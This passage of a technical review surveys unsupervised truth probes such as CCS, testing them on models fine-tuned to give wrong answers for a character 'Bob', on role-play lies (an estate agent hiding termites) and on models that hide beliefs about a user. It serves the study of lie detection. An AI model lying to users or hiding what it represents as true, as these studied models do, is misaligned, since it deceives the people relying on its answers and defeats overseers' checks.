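Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd questions and answers before each ordinary question. According to these answers, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they receive, so the team expected them to answer the ordinary question incorrectly more often, even if their hidden states still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

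| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | With the prefix | CCS | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

Only UnifiedQA's answers became much worse, so the other five models provide little evidence on this question. On UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while CCS accuracy rose by 1.7. Other probes also lost little accuracy. The top-component method fell by 2.1 points, and logistic regression stayed at about 90%.

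The CCS result comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder, which writes the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers. They think this suggests that states further from the output are more robust. A researcher who had used only the decoder would have reached the opposite conclusion about CCS.

It is also unclear whether the falsehoods in the prefix made the model's answers worse. Burns and colleagues got similar results when the answers in the prefix were correct, and they suggest that the prefix may simply be unlike the text the model normally handles. On film reviews, the prefix made words such as "positive" and "negative" less likely and irrelevant words more likely, including many numbers like those in the prefix. The team thinks the model was partly imitating the prefix. But a model that tends to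 answer a question about a film with a number is no longer doing the task, which is different from representing the right answer and giving the wrong one.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes a more controlled test, in which the researchers trained models to make specific mistakes. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly for Alice and to make one specific error for Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he agrees that 32 + 45 = 87. With product reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

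The hidden states still contained the correct answers when the prompt named Bob. A supervised probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels did almost as well as one trained on Alice's. In the main experiment, the researchers tested whether a probe could find those answers without correct labels for Bob's prompts. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not its answers to hard ones, which are false.

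They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 on the hard questions. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. A score of 0 therefore means that a probe predicts the truth no better than the one trained to predict Bob's answers.

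| Probe, using contrast pairs | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Trained on everything, tested on Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top-component method | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Difference between true and false averages (uses labels) | 0.85 | 0.72 | not applicable |
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 0.89 | 0.75 | not applicable |

In the main experiment, a score of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and 0.75 to about 0.79. The gap between CCS and logistic regression varied a lot with the task. The two methods were almost equal on product reviews (0.93 and 0.92), but CCS recovered 0.35 and logistic regression 0.86 when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

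Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, supervised probes trained on Alice's prompts often started to predict Bob's wrong answers when the prompt named him. CCS and the top-component method rarely did this. Their probes that were accurate for Alice were usually accurate for Bob too, so a probe's accuracy on questions with known answers was a fair guide to its accuracy when the model's output was false. But many of these probes weren't very accurate even for Alice.

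The last column of the table shows the most damaging result for CCS. Collin Burns had defended CCS by arguing that it can train on the questions nobody can answer. But when the researchers trained CCS on all the questions, with both names, it recovered only 0.15 of the gap, even though they used correct labels to choose its sign. They conclude that CCS and the top-component method don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

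A plausible reason is that "true" and "what the named person would say" always match in Alice's prompts. Adding Bob's prompts to the training set separates these two features, and both satisfy the consistency rule. CCS may then find the second, much as it found a character's opinion in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. However, the full training set also contained harder questions, and the experiment doesn't show which change made CCS do worse.

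The results also depended heavily on prompt wording. With Mistral 7B, the researchers replaced the single prompt format with at least ten varied ones per dataset. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 0.67 to zero, while logistic regression on the same pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. CCS rose back to 0.52 when every varied text ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?" With that ending, the top-component method recovered 0.67 even when trained on everything, slightly more than logistic regression did from Alice's easy questions (0.65). So training on unanswerable questions can work, at least for one method on one model, if the prompt directs the model to judge the statement.

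The same probes can also flag suspect answers without having to supply the right ones. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. With CCS probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.95 for the best supervised probes. Some of this separation may come from the name. But the CCS version scored only 0.69 to 0.73 on three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the name can't explain all of the separation.

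A probe may recover the truth more easily from quirky models than from a model that gives false answers without having been deliberately trained to. Fine-tuning taught each quirky model both correct and wrong answers on one narrow task, and a character's name in the prompt determined which it should give. The researchers doubt that, in an ordinary language model, every character's knowledge can be recovered in every context.

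### When the text itself asserts something false

A false statement earlier in the text can also change what a probe reports about a later one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing a premise before each claim and describing the premise as "correct" or "incorrect". In one dataset, the premise is a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and a claim might be "The children are wet". In the other, the premises are scientific facts and the claims are answers to school science questions.

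The table shows the average probability that CCS probes on Llama-2-7B assigned to the claim. The researchers trained these probes on texts whose premises were all described as correct.

| Claim | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Science answer that the premise supports | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Science answer that the premise contradicts | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Picture claim that the premise supports | 0.87 | 0.82 |
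| Picture claim that the premise contradicts | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A reader can reasonably trust the text, in which case "incorrect" should cancel or reverse a premise's effect, or rely on their own knowledge and ignore the label. The probes did roughly the first with the science questions and the second with the pictures. A well-informed reader would do the reverse, because they already know that New York is in the northern hemisphere but have only the text to go on for a picture they can't see. The training texts may partly explain the probes' behavior, since none of them described a premise as incorrect.

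Other shifts are clearly errors. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random letters, these probes' output still shifted about half as much as it did with the real premise. An unrelated premise shifted it 55% as much on the science questions and 71% as much on the pictures. For CCS probes trained on claims without any premise, random letters and unrelated sentences had about as much effect as relevant evidence.

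In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was also more likely than the base version to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradicted its own assessment. There is some evidence that models use these directions to draw conclusions. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of true premises towards "false", using directions from supervised probes and from contrast-consistent reflection, a variant of CCS. This lowered the probability of claims that followed from those premises by at most about ten percentage points.

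Whether context sensitivity is a fault depends on what someone wants to know. A probe that ignored the text couldn't be used to check whether the children in the picture are wet. But if a model invents a fact in its first paragraph and draws a valid conclusion from it in the second, a context-sensitive probe may score the conclusion as true. Long exchanges make this worse because truth representations can drift a long way during a conversation, as the study that trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma 3 found.

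### Lies told on purpose

Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie because they knew of no suitable set-up, but they proposed doing so as a stress test in future work. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler came close to running that test in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. They generated 208 replies and sorted them by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest answers.

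The probes were trained only on simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and their negations. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Probe | Simple statements on a new topic | Role-playing replies |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Difference between true and false averages | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
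| Bürger and colleagues' own method | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |

Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, lost more accuracy than CCS did, so labels alone didn't solve the problem. CCS had an extra disadvantage because a reply in a conversation has no negated version to compare it with. The probe has to score the reply by itself, and CCS scores are less reliable for a single text than for comparing the two texts in a pair.

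In principle, CCS should have found much the same direction as Bürger and colleagues' method. They model a hidden state, after subtracting the average for its dataset, as

τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses under negation. Negating a statement flips both τ and p, so the two states in a contrast pair are τ(t_G + t_P) and τ(−t_G + t_P). Their sum is 2τ·t_P and their difference is 2τ·t_G. The consistency loss therefore penalises any use of t_P, leaving t_G, the direction their own method learns from labels. CCS's large spread across runs suggests that the problem comes from the training or from features this simple model leaves out.

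Lie detectors that do well on role-playing may still be detecting something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. CCS was not among them. The most similar probe takes the first principal component of the differences between hidden states under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be untruthful. On Llama 3.3 70B, it separated true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, or 0.82 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt.

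The same probe failed badly when truth conflicted with following instructions. In this test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The probe's AUROC was 0.07, meaning it nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. Seven of the other probes also had AUROCs below 0.5, including ones trained on labelled facts. CCS could plausibly make the same mistake, because its consistency rule only requires a property that is true of one text in a pair and false of the other, and "follows the instruction" is such a property.

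von Klinski and colleagues avoided this failure with a supervised probe whose training data included cases where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters' false answers even when the prompts were the same.

Lies that come from training are harder to study, because the model may have learned to represent the false statements as true. Cooney examined seven families of such models from earlier work and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If there is no hidden belief, the probe is not wrong when it fails to find one. Proving that a hidden belief exists already requires some form of lie detection, so the test is partly circular.

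The beliefs of Cooney's own models show in their written reasoning. One of these models treats the user as a woman when translating into French, where the grammar depends on gender, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors, none of them CCS, did badly on these models, with median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test CCS on models that deliberately state falsehoods. Wen and colleagues used common misconceptions, Li and colleagues used hallucinations, and Canavan and colleagues used distracting features in the prompt. Cooney's models would allow a direct test. A researcher could train CCS on unrelated questions, ask the model whether the user is a woman, and compare the probe's answer with the model's reasoning. The test would need many hidden beliefs to be informative, because a probe has an even chance of being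 right about any one of them by luck.

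## Can the search be solved exactly instead of trained?

Researchers can calculate the best direction directly, without random starting weights or gradient descent, if they change the objective slightly. Schouten and Bloem published a method for doing this in November 2025. It matched CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable and did about as well as a typical CCS run on the others. The calculation also gives a sign of whether a dataset contains several features that could be mistaken for truth, but it doesn't show which of them is truth.

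### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

A matrix turns one vector into another, which usually points in a different direction. An *eigenvector* is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its *eigenvalue*, which can stretch, shrink or reverse it. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. But it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and 1.

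Eigenvectors solve searches in which the score of a direction w is wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix and w has length 1. At the highest score, turning w very slightly makes no difference. EleutherAI shows that this happens only if w is an eigenvector, meaning Aw = λw for some number λ. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀAw = λ, so the eigenvalue is the score. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore has the highest score, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue has the lowest. Standard software can compute both. Unlike the CCS loss, this kind of score has no inferior local minima where a search can get stuck.

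### Turning contrast pairs into an eigenproblem

Let a and b be the dot products of a direction w with a pair's centred "Yes" and "No" states, x⁺ and x⁻. Schouten and Bloem look for a direction where a + b is small compared with a and b. They build a matrix C whose rows are the sums x⁺ + x⁻, and a matrix D whose rows are the differences x⁺ − x⁻. A feature that flips sign between the two texts cancels in C and adds up in D, while a feature they share does the opposite. Along a contrastive direction, the sums should therefore vary less than the hidden states do, and the differences should vary more.

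The *difference form* (DRC, for difference-relative contrast) makes this comparison by subtraction. For one pair,

(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab

(a − b)² − (a² + b²) = −2ab

The two results differ only in sign. The direction that shrinks the sums most is therefore also the one that makes the differences grow most, and a researcher can start from either. If the rows of X⁺ are the "Yes" states and the rows of X⁻ are the "No" states, the matrix for the sums is

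M = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

and the matrix for the differences is −M. Both have the same eigenvectors, with the signs of the eigenvalues reversed. The candidate for truth is the eigenvector of M with the lowest eigenvalue, since this makes the products ab as negative as possible overall.

The difference form keeps only the part of the top-component method's objective that rewards totals with opposite signs.

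The *ratio form* (RRC, for ratio-relative contrast) minimises the relative measure of consistency from the earlier discussion of the loss, which can be rewritten as

mean((a + b)²) / mean(a² + b²) = 1 + 2 · mean(ab) / mean(a² + b²)

For the differences, the plus sign on the right becomes a minus. The two ratios add up to 2, so sums and differences again give the same directions in opposite order. Minimising the ratio is a *generalised* eigenproblem, which has a second matrix on the right-hand side and can also be solved exactly.

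Neither form removes the sign ambiguity, because if w is an eigenvector, so is −w.

### An example with three features

Suppose a hidden state has three independent entries, truth, topic and noise, each with mean zero. Truth is 1 or −1, with opposite signs in the two texts of each pair. Topic has variance 9 and is the same in both texts. Noise has variance 4 and varies independently between the two texts.

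| Feature | Variance of states | Variance of differences | Variance of sums | Difference form, per pair | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Topic | 9 | 0 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Noise | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The top-component method picks noise, which has the largest variance among the differences, at 8. The method's answers would therefore be no better than guessing. The difference form averages 2ab, which gives −2 for truth (one total is 1 and the other −1), 18 for topic (the totals are equal), and 0 for noise (the totals are unrelated). Truth has both the lowest value and the lowest ratio.

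The two forms can disagree when a second feature also flips. Suppose the second feature is sentiment instead of topic, and it is 3 or −3 and flips in 90% of pairs. Its value in the difference form is 2 × 9 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −14.4, which is lower than the −2 for truth, so the difference form selects sentiment. The ratio form selects truth, which has a ratio of 0, compared with 0.2 for sentiment. The difference form therefore still favours features with high variance.

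The ratio form has a different weakness when there are fewer training pairs than entries in a hidden state. There are then usually many directions along which a + b is exactly zero for every pair. All of them have a ratio of 0, and most have nothing to do with truth, so we need an extra rule to choose between them. The difference form avoids selecting directions with little variation because their eigenvalues are close to zero.

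The difference form is also closely related to contrast-consistent reflection, the CCS variant that Schouten, Bloem and others had used in their earlier work on premises and claims. That method looks for a boundary that acts as a mirror, so that reflecting the "No" state gives the "Yes" state. The squared distance between the reflected state and the "Yes" state is

|x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4ab

The first part is the same for every direction, so the best mirror is the one with the lowest sum of the products ab. With squared distances, reflection and the difference form give the same answer.

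Schouten and Bloem had hoped that the sums would give the best direction for classifying statements and the differences the best one for intervening on the model. Since both give the same directions, they couldn't separate the two. An exact solution that classifies well can still be the wrong direction for an intervention, as the earlier example with the states (3, 2) and (1, 2) shows. The weights (1, −1) satisfied the consistency rule, while (1, 0) was the direction for turning a true state into a false one. If the shared feature is 2 or −2 equally often, the ratio form gives (1, −1) and the difference form gives about (1, −0.88). The top-component method gives (1, 0).

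### How accurate are the exact solutions?

Schouten and Bloem tested both forms on the nine datasets they had used for their 30 CCS seeds. On the five where CCS was reliable, the difference form was within one percentage point of the median CCS accuracy, and the ratio form was within two. These five include the three datasets on which the top-component method failed at the full stop. On the statements about cities, for example, both forms were 99% accurate, while the top-component method was 51% accurate. The leading component of the differences must have varied a lot there without reliably flipping within pairs, much like the noise in the example.

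The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the four less reliable datasets.

| Dataset | Token | CCS: lowest / median / highest | Top component | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Answer | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| SNLI | Answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA | Answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE | Answer | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
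| EntailmentBank | Full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | Full stop | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | Full stop | 47 / 47 / 52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | Full stop | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

Both forms scored within the range of the CCS seeds on every row. Averaged over the eight rows, the difference form was 69% accurate and the ratio form 68%, compared with 70% for the median CCS run, 56% for the worst and 77% for the best. On average, then, an exact solution is about as accurate as a typical CCS run, without the risk of a bad random start or the chance of a good one. The exact solutions were close to guessing on COPA and RTE, so the random start can't have been the main problem there.

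### EleutherAI's earlier version

A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere had worked on an exact alternative to CCS in spring 2023 and published the results in 2024. The method, VINC, is named after its three terms: variance, invariance and negative covariance. VINC-S adds a term for supervision. It starts with several paraphrases of each statement and finds the direction that maximises

wᵀ(α·A_var + β·A_inv + γ·A_neg + σ·A_sup)w

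The researcher chooses the four weights α, β, γ and σ. The variance term rewards scores that differ widely between questions, after averaging over paraphrases. The invariance term penalises different scores for paraphrases of the same statement. The negative-covariance term rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. The last term uses labels and rewards a large gap between the average true state and the average false one. The solution is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue.

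Several other methods are special cases. Equal weights on variance and negative covariance give the top-component method. The label term alone gives the difference between the true and false averages. The negative-covariance term alone, with one wording per question, gives the difference form that Schouten and Bloem later tested.

In the three-feature example, with no paraphrases or labels, truth scores 2α + 2γ, topic 18α − 18γ and noise 8α. When both weights are 1, these scores are 4, 0 and 8, so noise scores highest. Truth scores highest once γ is more than three times α. Paraphrases can also help if the noise depends on the wording. Averaging over four paraphrases cuts the variance of the noise from 4 to 1, which lowers its score from 8 to 2 with both weights still at 1. Truth then scores highest even before the invariance term penalises the noise.

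EleutherAI also goes beyond mean-centring by using LEACE to erase any information a linear classifier could use to tell which answer a text ends with or which paraphrase it uses. The direction's sign still comes from labelled examples.

The extra terms made little difference. On the quirky models, the best settings beat the top-component method by less than 0.04 in AUROC. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, and the label term was no better than the variance term. The team called the project's experiments "largely unsuccessful" because it found no method that predictably generalized better to new settings.

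The negative covariance term made VINC-S worse on average across layers, which seems to conflict with the later finding that using that term alone (the difference form) matched CCS on Llama-2-7B. But Schouten and Bloem used one middle layer and trained and tested on the same kind of question, while EleutherAI tested transfer to harder questions for which the model had learned to give wrong answers. A direction that does well on the same kind of question could still do badly on that transfer test.

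VINC's matrix depends only on averages and covariances, so a program can update it as new data arrive without storing every hidden state. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the program needs to store about 17 million numbers. Laurito and colleagues made VINC the default in CCS-Lib and report that it takes less time to train than CCS.

### What the spread of eigenvalues reveals

An eigenproblem produces many directions, each with its own eigenvalue. If the pairs isolate a single contrastive feature, the first eigenvalue should stand out. Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten most contrastive eigenvalues for each dataset at the answer token. One eigenvalue stood out for Amazon reviews and two for COPA, while those for SNLI were more evenly spread. The eigenvalues were consistently more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was less reliable.

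This suggests why training runs with different random seeds find different directions. When several directions are about equally contrastive, their losses are similar, so the random starting point can determine which one a run finds.

The exact solution has a related weakness. It always gives the same direction for the same data, but that direction can depend heavily on which questions happen to be in the training set. Suppose two features have eigenvalues of −2 and −1.9 per pair, and a chance correlation in the sample adds a cross-term of 0.05 between them. The lowest eigenvector then turns by 22.5 degrees. If the −1.9 were 0 instead, the same cross-term would turn it by only 1.4 degrees.

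Checking the spread takes no labels, so a researcher could do it even for questions that nobody can answer. But an even spread could mean either that several features are competing or that the model never computes the answer, which would leave no prominent truth direction to find. The comparison covers nine datasets, one layer and one model, and it relies on judging a chart by eye rather than on a numerical cut-off.

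### A closer look at COPA

COPA shows how a researcher can follow up on such a warning. Each prompt describes an event, offers two possible causes or effects, and asks which is more likely. The two texts in a pair differ only in whether they end in "choice 1" or "choice 2".

The best CCS seed reached 68% at the answer token, so the hidden states contained some information about the answer. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme totals along the first eigenvector to find out what it represented instead. Four of these examples are shown here.

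| Event | Option with the high total | Total | Option with the low total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.2 | His guests were gracious. | −2.3 |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him. | 2.3 | I smiled at him. | −2.9 |
| The shirt shrunk. | I poured bleach on it. | 1.7 | I put it in the dryer. | −2.2 |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.1 | I lit a candle. | −2.2 |

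The options with high totals are all more unpleasant than their alternatives. The ones about confronting the man and burning dinner are sensible answers, but the ones about hungry guests and bleach are not, so the direction seems to track sentiment. When neither option was much worse than the other, the totals were close to zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", they were 0.04 for "The car accelerated" and 0.33 for "The car door opened".

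Sentiment satisfies the consistency rule on many of these pairs because one option is often more positive than the other. This distractor occurs naturally in a standard dataset that Burns and colleagues used in their original test.

The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS seeds. The second principal component of the differences did about as well, at 71%, so the improvement came from looking past the first direction and didn't require the new eigenproblem.

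Someone could have rejected the first direction here without knowing any of the correct answers, because people can recognise sentiment by reading the examples. That would be much harder if the direction tracked an expert's opinion, since the examples would look the same as examples of truth. The evidence that the first direction tracks sentiment is also informal, because it comes from reading examples rather than from measuring how well the direction predicts sentiment labels.

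### Truth and negation share a subspace

The same method can look for several features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem took four statements about each city, varying the country and the word "not":

| Statement | True? | Right country? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Spain. | Yes | No | Yes |

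They then ran the difference form on the sum of all four states instead of the sum of two. Each property in the table is "Yes" for two statements and "No" for the other two, so a feature that represents it can cancel in the sum. On cities not used in training, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they named the right country, ignoring "not", and the third by whether they contained "not".

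This result reproduces the finding of Bürger and colleagues that truth and negation are encoded together. The first eigenvector corresponds to their general truth direction, and the second to their truth direction that reverses when a statement is negated. They count two dimensions rather than three because they subtract separate averages from affirmative and negated statements, which removes the effect of "not". We can learn little about the model from the right angles between the three eigenvectors, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen that way.

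Bürger and colleagues averaged out variation unrelated to truth in Llama-3-8B's hidden states and found that two principal components explained over 60% of the truth-related variance. The same components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw states. Adding sentences with "and" or "or" and translations into German produced no prominent third component. But true and false statements about cities remained separable even after the team removed both directions, apparently because of features specific to that topic, so they conclude only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

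The choice of contrast pairs determines which of these features flip:

| What differs within a pair | Truth | Right country | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "not" | Flips | Shared | Flips |
| The country | Flips | Flips | Shared |
| Both | Shared | Flips | Flips |

If the two statements in a pair differ only in the word "not", centring removes the word's average effect, and truth is the only one of the three features that still flips. If they differ only in the country, truth and "right country" both flip in every pair. These two features match on affirmative statements and are opposites on negated ones, but a consistency rule can't separate them, however exactly a researcher solves for it.

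### Which direction is truth?

Vicidomini (2026) encountered this problem with another exact method in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. The method uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and takes the dominant direction of the differences between their hidden states. Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair reverses their difference d but doesn't change the matrix ddᵀ that the pair contributes, so the direction stays the same. The calculation therefore needs labels only to fix the overall sign, although whoever writes such pairs has to know which sentence is true.

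On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a direction found from affirmative statements ranked new affirmative statements by truth almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements its AUROC was 0.079, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the dominant direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the truth direction that reverses under negation, but only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

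The general truth direction was still present in this model. When Vicidomini computed it using labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. But it wasn't the dominant direction, although it was in the Llama-2-7B experiment. The two experiments used different methods and data, so we can't attribute the change to the model alone. Still, we clearly can't identify the truth direction just by picking the dominant one.

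A single direction can also be too narrow. Across 14 small models, Vicidomini compared the dominant direction with a supervised probe on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. The probe had the higher AUROC in every model, by 0.007 to 0.150. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.062 on CounterFact alone but 0.203 when the data also included TruthfulQA. The best direction seems to vary with the kind of fact, and solving exactly for one direction can't fix that.

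Removing the dependence on the seed can make a bad result more certain. In the earlier example, where a distractor contributes 3 or −3 to each difference and truth contributes 1 or −1, about a fifth of random CCS starts moved towards truth. The difference form gives the distractor an eigenvalue of −4.5 per pair and truth −0.5, so it always selects the distractor. The ratio form gives both a ratio of 0, so it cannot distinguish them.

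Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of unsupervised methods, such as sorting political statements by party instead of truth, can go unnoticed when nobody has labels to check the answers. With CCS, disagreement between seeds would sometimes reveal the problem. An exact method returns the same answer every time, so the remaining warning sign is the spread of eigenvalues, which can also miss a dominant distractor. In the example, the distractor's eigenvalue is nine times as large as the one for truth, so the dataset would appear to contain a single clean feature.

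## Which other repairs have been tried, and what did they fix?

An exact solution removes the risk of a bad random start, but it can still select a distractor. Cluster normalisation tries to remove the distractor by centring groups of similar questions separately. It raised CCS accuracy from near chance to 77% in two tests with planted distractors, but made no noticeable difference in a later test on maths problems. Using labels from an easier task and combining many probes helped on some datasets and failed on others.

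### Centring similar questions together

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the probes learned the combination of the answer and the extra word. Suppose one entry of the hidden state encodes that combination:

| End of the text | Entry | After ordinary centring | After centring each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
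| negative, Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This entry averages 0 over all the "positive" texts, so ordinary centring leaves it unchanged. Within the "Banana" group, it is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting that group's average removes it. The difference between true and false texts remains, because "positive" is the right answer for some reviews in each group and the wrong one for others.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes how to find such groups without labels:

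1. Average the two hidden states in each pair. Truth has opposite signs in the two texts and cancels, while features that both texts share remain.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of groups itself. The smallest group allowed has five pairs.
3. Within each group, subtract the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" states.
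4. Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

The researchers centred the test questions all together, because a new question might not belong to any of the groups found in training.

The table shows accuracy in percent on Mistral-7B, with the CCS figures averaged over 50 probes. The first two tests used film reviews. The other three used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions, with the three prompts that Farquhar and colleagues compared.

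| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | Top component | Top component with clustering | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Default prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering closed 59% of the gap between CCS and logistic regression in the random-word test and 72% in the opinion test. The opinion result is harder to interpret because the researchers say that clustering removed Alice's opinion, but also report that her opinion had influenced only a few of the ordinary CCS probes on this model. Across the six models they tried, clustering helped less in the opinion test than in the random-word test, and on Phi-2 it made the opinion-test probes worse.

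Clustering did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt, because those three tests had no planted feature that differed between questions for it to remove. The researchers state that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

They also repeated the experiment in which Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B mostly stayed accurate and none reproduced Alice's wrong answers, so there was no failure to repair. The accuracy of the model's own answers on texts about companies did fall, from 96% to 39%. The researchers suspect that the earlier failure depended on the size of Chinchilla, which is ten times as large as Mistral-7B.

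Centring each group separately also makes the balance of answers more important. If "Yes" is correct for every question in a group, centring removes truth from that group, just as it would from a whole dataset. In a group of five questions with random answers, the chance that all five have the same correct answer is 1 in 16. The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which answer is correct. Otherwise, clustering could group the questions by their correct answers, and centring would remove the feature the probe is meant to find. The researchers say this assumption seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

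Canavan and colleagues retested the method in 2026 on maths problems where a professor endorses one of two solutions. It didn't appreciably improve either CCS or the top-component method. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each problem, whereas "Banana" and "Shed" divide all the reviews into two groups. Two problems where the professor backs the first solution may not have similar hidden states, so clustering may not group them together. Canavan and colleagues didn't run the method on their other datasets.

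### Replacing the loss with a mirror

Schouten and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent reflection to make training more stable. Like the midpoint-displacement loss, it works with the geometry of the pair instead of probabilities. It looks for a direction w of length 1 that minimises the average of

|x⁺ − Px⁻|, where P = I − 2wwᵀ

Multiplying a state by P reflects it in the boundary at right angles to w. The loss is zero if every "No" state is the mirror image of its "Yes" state. Suppose the true text has the state (1, 2, 0) and the false text (−1, 2, 0), where the first entry is truth, the second is the topic, and the third never varies:

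| Direction | False state after reflection | Distance from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Topic (0, 1, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | 4.5 |
| Unused (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) | 2 |

CCS needs a confidence loss because its consistency loss is zero for the unused direction. Reflection along that direction doesn't move the false state, so the distance stays at 2 and a single loss term is enough. Because w has a fixed length, the weights also can't grow without limit.

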